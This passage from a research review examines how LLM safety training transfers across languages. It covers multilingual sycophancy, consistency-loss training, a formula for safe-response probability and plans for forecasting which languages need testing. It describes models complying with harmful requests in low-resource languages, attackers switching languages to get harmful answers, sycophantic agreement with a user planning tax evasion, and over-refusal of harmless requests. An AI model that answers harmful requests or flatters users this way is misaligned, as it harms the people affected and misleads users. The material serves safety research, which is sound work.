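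The researchers also argue that evasive or irrelevant answers are much more common in the Indian languages, but in their figures, 56% of responses in English, 50% in Hindi and 56% in Gujarati were neither refusals nor harmful.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a data vendor's report, tested one typological feature, basic word order, and found that it had no meaningful effect on safety. The results instead followed the availability of data. This is a reason for caution about attributing to word order the lower refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues found in verb-final languages such as Korean and Hindi.

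Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, point to tokenization instead. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or plan something harmful. In one example, a user plans to evade taxes and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. They wrote one reply that agrees and one that doesn't, then compared the probability per token that six models assigned to each reply in 38 languages.

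Mistral 7B preferred the agreeing reply 28% of the time in high-resource languages and 57% in the lowest-resource group, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose with the number of tokens per word. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers are better suited to Indian languages, were about as sycophantic in the middle group, mostly Indian languages, as in high-resource languages. Developers who design a tokenizer for Indian languages usually also train on more text in them, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two, although Shah and colleagues describe it as causal evidence that safety depends on vocabulary coverage. Training the same model on the same text with different tokenizers would isolate the tokenizer's effect.

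The measure may also overstate the problem. A model that understood neither reply might choose each about half the time, and four of the six models chose the agreeing reply between 45% and 57% of the time in the lowest-resource group. The increase was nearly as large for neutral topics, such as diet, as for dangerous ones. Both results could mean that the models understand these languages poorly, not that safety training in particular failed to transfer.

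Shah and colleagues also found that a regression explained considerably more of the variation when it included language family and script as well as resource level. For Llama 3.1, the share explained rose from 32% to 61%. However, the 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts. If the regression has a separate term for each family and script, randomly assigned labels would be expected to improve the fit by about as much or more, so the increase is not good evidence that language structure matters.

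### Training that narrows the gap

Some newer methods make safety more equal by changing how the model represents requests. Bu and colleagues add a second loss to English DPO. During training, they give the model translations of the same prompt, take one vector of activations for each language, and scale every vector to a length of 1. The loss pushes these vectors to point the same way:

consistency loss = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + exp(σ₂/τ) + … ) ]

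The singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how far the set of vectors extends along perpendicular directions, and τ is a constant. For two languages with cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). Both are 1 if the vectors are unrelated, but they become 1.41 and 0 if the vectors match, which gives a lower loss. The method needs translated prompts but no translated responses.

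The table gives the percentage of safe responses from Qwen2.5-7B in six of the ten languages they tested.

| Language | Before training | English DPO | English DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Arabic | 93.9 | 96.1 | 98.3 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |

English DPO barely helped in Swahili, while the consistency loss nearly closed the gap. On a separate set of harmful requests, training with the consistency loss also reduced harmful answers in five languages absent from its training data, from 8.1% to 0.5% on average, compared with 3.6% for English DPO alone.

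Ordinary English DPO improved safety in other languages less in larger Qwen models. In the five low-resource languages, it raised the safety rate by an average of 22 points in the 1.5B model, 14 points in the 3B model and 10 points in the 7B model. Bu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for language-specific representations. English training also transferred less well in the 70B Llama model, and Boguraev and colleagues found that distance between languages had a steeper effect in some comparisons of larger models. Both results fit this explanation.

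Like Ivanova's study, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) finds harmful and harmless prompts less clearly separated in low-resource languages than in English. The size of this difference correlates strongly with how often attacks succeed. Training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the difference as a signal reduced successful attacks in low-resource languages to near zero.

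These methods leave the grammar of Swahili and the model's tokenizer unchanged, so neither can be a fixed barrier to safety. As Aziz and colleagues argued, the model seems to have the information it needs, but English training alone doesn't connect that information to refusal. This fits the finding in *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) that suppressing safety neurons shared between languages makes the model less safe in several languages at once. Typology could still be one reason the connection was initially weak, but Gemma-2-9B again did much better than Qwen in Swahili, giving safe responses 94% of the time before any of this training.

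The results also seem to conflict with those of Veitsman and colleagues, who made two languages' activations more similar without improving task performance much. One difference is that Bu and colleagues aligned the languages and fine-tuned the model at the same time. Veitsman and colleagues aligned the languages first, and the later fine-tuning could have undone the alignment.

Bu and colleagues checked for side effects mainly with multiple-choice exams. Qwen's average score across languages fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. These exams don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests. A model that refused almost everything in Swahili would get a high safety rate, so the method also needs a test on ordinary Swahili requests.

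## Could language features forecast where safety training fails?

To test a model's safety in one language, developers need translated requests, people who can check the translations and a reliable way to judge the answers. Few developers can do this in a hundred languages after every round of training. If developers could forecast which languages English safety training will fail in, they could test those first.

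### What a forecast has to predict

The forecast should predict how refusals change. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests in English and tests it in Swahili before and after:

change in refusal = refusal rate after training − refusal rate before training

The developer has to calculate this separately for harmful and harmless requests. If refusal of harmful Swahili requests rises from 20% to 70% and refusal of harmless ones from 5% to 8%, the training has carried over. If refusal of harmless requests instead rises to 55%, the model has mostly learned to refuse Swahili. Reporting only the difference between the two rates would hide some failures. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones has the same 30-point difference as a model that refuses 30% of harmful requests and no harmless ones.

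Most published results, such as those of Aziz and colleagues, are refusal rates at one point in time rather than changes in those rates. They also depend on any safety training that the developers did in languages other than English, so they don't show how much English safety training transferred to other languages.

A low compliance rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the request. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of harmful and harmless prompts in African languages, counts incoherent and off-target answers separately. Such answers to harmless prompts were more common in African languages than in English. Igbo had many more than Chichewa, although the benchmark puts both in its lowest resource tier. The link between resource level and failure became clear only when the researchers combined harmful and off-target answers. A forecast of compliance alone could therefore rate a language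 as safe when the model can't answer coherently in it.

### A formula for safe responses

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates several reasons why a model might fail in a language. The researchers gave 315 harmful prompts in 10 languages to 16 commercial models from five families, mostly the smaller models in each. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each configuration, for about 1.9 million responses, and used another model to judge whether each was safe.

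Their formula comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from a question's difficulty:

probability of a safe response = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- **θ**: how safe the model is in general.
- **δ**: how much safer or less safe this particular model is in this language.
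- **β**: how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English.
- **γ**: how much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model.
- **τ**: how much harder this particular prompt is in this language, beyond γ.
- **α**: the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If α is 1 and θ − β is 2, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If another language adds 1.5 to the difficulty, the net score falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. If α were 3, the same change would lower the probability from 99.8% to 82%.

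The 1.5 could come from γ, τ or δ, and these have different remedies. If every model does worse on nearly every prompt, the cause is the language (γ). If every model fails on one prompt, the translation may be at fault (τ). If only one model does worse, the cause is probably its training (δ). To separate the terms, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all the languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for those prompts.

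### When English is the least safe language

English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Configurations of the same model are not independent, so counting by model is more informative. With one standard setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. If the ten languages were equally safe, this would happen by chance for one or two models. On a second set of prompts, English was the least safe language in 22 of 53 configurations.

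The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses from the Grok models. The last column leaves out responses that the provider blocked or that showed the model had not understood the language.

| Language | Unsafe responses | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The correction barely changes the results, so incomprehension doesn't explain them. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found a similar split, with English the safest language for open-weight models but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Sonnet.

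A forecast that uses only features of the language can't predict this reversal. Grok was less safe in English than in Javanese, while OpenAI's GPT models were often least safe in Javanese or Swahili. A forecast based on word order, typological distance or web text gives Javanese the same score whichever developer's model is being tested, so it must rank Javanese as riskier than English for both families or for neither, and it will be wrong about one of them. Better typological data can't fix this, because language features could at best predict γ in the formula above, and the reversal is in δ.

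However, the reversal doesn't rule out that safety training weakens with distance. For example, Grok's English answers could be less safe because xAI trained it to be more forthcoming in English. A before-and-after experiment might still find that English safety training helps less in distant languages. To decide where to test, a developer would need to know how safe the model is in each language before the training and how much the training is likely to change that.

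### What explains the prompt-specific gap?

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered more for the extreme cases. The largest values of τ came from a prompt about hot-wiring a car, which the Bengali translation turned into a question about warming up a car. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 106 of the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they checked.

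Prompts that needed more tokens in translation than in English did not have higher values of τ either (correlation 0.01). But τ measures only what remains after γ accounts for the difficulty common to all prompts in a language. If a tokenizer splits every Javanese sentence badly, the effect would mostly be in γ, where this test can't detect it. The same is true if all the translations into a language are equally poor.

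Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so most of the variation is specific to individual prompts. Even an accurate forecast for Swahili as a whole would not show which Swahili requests get harmful answers.

### What the result for unseen languages means

Zhang and colleagues also left out one language at a time, fitted the formula to the other nine and predicted whether responses in the omitted language would be safe. The average AUC was 0.875, which means a randomly chosen safe response had a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time.

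Developers need to know which languages will be less safe, and the formula can't predict this for an unseen language. It has no estimates of γ, δ or τ for that language, so it relies on which models are safer in general and which prompts are harder. Including τ made no difference to the result. The formula can predict that Grok will answer more harmful Swahili prompts than DeepSeek, but not whether Swahili will be less safe than Thai. If every response in Swahili became less safe by a similar amount, the AUC could stay the same.

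The comparison with simpler methods is also an easy one. Averaging by language scored 0.5, the same as guessing, because a held-out language has no data to average. Averaging each prompt's results over the other languages would be a stronger baseline, but the researchers did not include it.

Researchers could try to forecast differences between languages by predicting γ from typology and resource level. But this study has only nine values of γ, one for each language except English, which is too few to compare several predictors.

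### Has anyone tested such a forecast?

No published study seems to have fitted typological features to refusal rates and then tested the predictions on languages left out of the fit. The sycophancy regression by Shah and colleagues comes closest, but they tested it on the same languages they used to build it. It would also give no estimate for a language from a family not in their data.

da Silva and Westphall, in *Além da Distância Linguística*, compare typological distance with specialized training as explanations for successful attacks. They use distances from URIEL+, eight assistants specialized for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian, and attacks in 13 languages. Such assistants are useful because they vary the training while the distances stay fixed. But a feature can help explain results in known languages without predicting them in new ones.

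Other researchers have tested safety classifiers, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe, on unseen languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that its classifier did about as well in languages missing from its training data as in the languages it was trained on. Going from two training languages to four helped considerably, and adding more helped less. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and trains a classifier on 13 high-resource languages chosen from those clusters. Both projects suggest that a few well-chosen languages can cover many others, but labeling text transfers more easily than refusing, since some models represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Neither project used typology to predict in which languages its classifier would fail.

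*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines a direction associated with the assistant's persona in Qwen3-32B. The direction was more similar to the English one in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl. Accounting for tokens per word reduced the standardized coefficient for web share from 0.83 to 0.65 in the 26 languages where the researchers could count words, so tokenization explains only part of the relationship. The persona direction doesn't measure refusal, but the result suggests that web share will be a strong baseline for forecasting where safety training fails.

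### Lessons from predicting other abilities

Researchers have more experience forecasting ordinary task performance than failures of safety training. Rankers such as LangRank choose a source language, while other methods predict the score itself. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on the same grade-school math problems in 15 languages and predicted the results from model size, whether the model reasons before answering, amount of web text, typological distance from English and tokens per word.

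An increase of one standard deviation in web text multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. The same increase in typological distance had a detectable but much smaller effect, multiplying the odds by about 0.78. Part of that effect may be due to the tokenizer, since distance and tokens per word correlated at 0.8. Larger models and reasoning models had smaller gaps between high- and low-resource languages, but neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect of distance. If safety follows the same pattern, typology could matter relatively more as models improve.

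For a language left out of the fit, the predicted average score was off by 3.2 percentage points, and the predicted score for a particular model was off by 6.0. Adding results from 10 of the 100 problem templates in that language reduced the errors to 2.4 and 4.2 points.

The language features explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages, which is the same obstacle as the English reversal. The formula's worst predictions were for models that behaved unusually. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where the formula predicted 75%, and no property of English could have predicted that gap.

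*ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024) captured more of this variation. It predicted how well a large model would do after fine-tuning by first testing proxies, which are substitute models that need less compute. A set of decision trees combined the proxies' scores with six URIEL distances and properties of the datasets.

The table gives the typical error for a language left out of the fit, in points on a 100-point scale. The first two rows cover translation into or out of English, and the others cover classifying what a user wants.

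| Model to predict | Best result without proxies | With all proxies |
|---|---|---|
| M2M100 (1.2B) | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| NLLB (1.3B) | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Proxies reduced the error far more than language features did. For NLLB, one of the best proxies was the same model before fine-tuning, which alone reduced the error to 5.4.

A developer could adapt this to safety by giving a small model the same English refusal training and testing it in every language. The savings would be smaller than in translation, because the small model needs the same translated requests and answer checks as the large one. Small models may also be misleading proxies, since English safety training transferred less well in some larger models. An earlier version of the same model may be a more practical proxy. A developer who has tested version 1 in every language could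 use those results to decide which languages to test first in version 2.

### A test of whether typology helps

Researchers could test a safety forecast in five steps:

1. Choose at least 20 languages from many families, making sure that distance from English and amount of text don't simply go together.
2. Measure how often a model refuses matched harmful and harmless requests in each language. Count incoherent answers separately.
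3. Train the model on English refusals and measure again. Repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Leave out one language family at a time, fit the forecast to the rest and predict both changes in refusal for the missing languages.
5. Compare the errors with those of a forecast that uses resource level alone.

The table lists the main predictors. Those in the last two rows can differ between models, so they are more likely to predict a reversal.

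| Predictor | Where it comes from | Same for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall syntactic distance from English | Typological database | Yes |
| A single relevant feature, such as verb position | Typological database | Yes |
| Share of training text | Common Crawl, or the developer's own records | Yes for Common Crawl |
| Tokens per word | The model's tokenizer | No |
| Overlap with English representations of harm | The model's activations | No |

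Researchers have to measure overlap separately in each model, because Oppong and colleagues got very different results for Swahili from one model to another. The measurement requires translated requests, but nobody has to judge the model's answers.

Leaving out whole language families when fitting the forecast matters because results in one language can predict results in a related one. If refusal rates in Polish and Czech move together, as Krasnodębska and colleagues report, a forecast fitted to Czech could do well on Polish without using anything general about grammar. Resource level is the right baseline because it is readily available, and typology is worth adding only if it improves on that baseline.

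Researchers also need to choose the features without looking at the languages they will use for testing. With 20 languages and hundreds of features, some feature will almost certainly match the safety results by luck. When Harmsen and colleagues predicted transfer from typological features, their predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.62 if they picked the single best feature using data from all the languages, but at 0.47 if they picked it using only the training languages.

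### An invented example with 20 languages

Suppose a developer can run full tests in only 5 of 20 languages (all numbers in this example are invented). English safety training helped least in languages A to E, but the developer doesn't know this yet. The table shows where four rankings place these five languages, with 1 as the highest predicted risk.

| Ranking | A | B | C | D | E | Found in five tests |
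|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least web text | 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Greatest typological distance | 3 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| Average of those two ranks | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Least overlap inside the model | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Picking five languages at random would find 1.25 of the worst five on average. Typological distance alone does worse than web text, but combining the two finds one more of them than web text alone. Typology can therefore be useful even when it is the weaker predictor.

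But the improvement depends entirely on language D, so one trial can't show that the combined ranking is better. Choosing languages at random would find three or more of the worst five about 7% of the time. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several models and source languages.

Language E has a fair amount of text and a grammar close to English, so every ranking based on language features rates it as low risk. Its risk shows up only in the measurement inside the model. E resembles real cases where a particular model does unexpectedly badly in a particular language.

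### Ordering tests and skipping them

A developer could use the combined ranking to decide which languages to test first. If the ranking is wrong, the developer finds some problems later than necessary. Even a modest improvement over ranking by resource level would be worthwhile, since the typological data are free.

Using the same ranking to decide which languages to leave untested is much riskier. In the example, the developer would release the model without testing E, and the five completed tests would not reveal the mistake. People looking for harmful answers can also try many languages and keep using the one that works, so a forecast that is accurate on average offers little protection if it misses one bad failure.

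The errors in existing forecasts are too large to justify skipping tests. The 6-point error for math would be acceptable if a developer only wanted to know whether a model scores about 40% or 80%. But the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses between 2% and 28% of the time. With a 6-point error, a forecast of 4% could not rule out an actual rate of 10%.

A short test in every language may be more useful than full tests in a few. The 2,000 requests needed for five tests of 400 would cover 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests in each of 20 languages. With 50 harmful requests, the standard error is about 7 percentage points when the true compliance rate is 50% and 4 points when it is 10%. A test of this size would easily reveal a failure like the 92% compliance rate that Ivanova found in Tajik, but it could not reliably separate 5% from 10%. The developer could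 then combine these results with the forecast, much as Enevoldsen and colleagues did with their 10 templates, and choose where to run the full tests.

Short tests still require a translator for each language, and often a person to check the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that automatic judges are promising but need human oversight, especially when the harm is subtle. It also reports that the gap between English and other languages varied by type of harm, so a short test should include several types.
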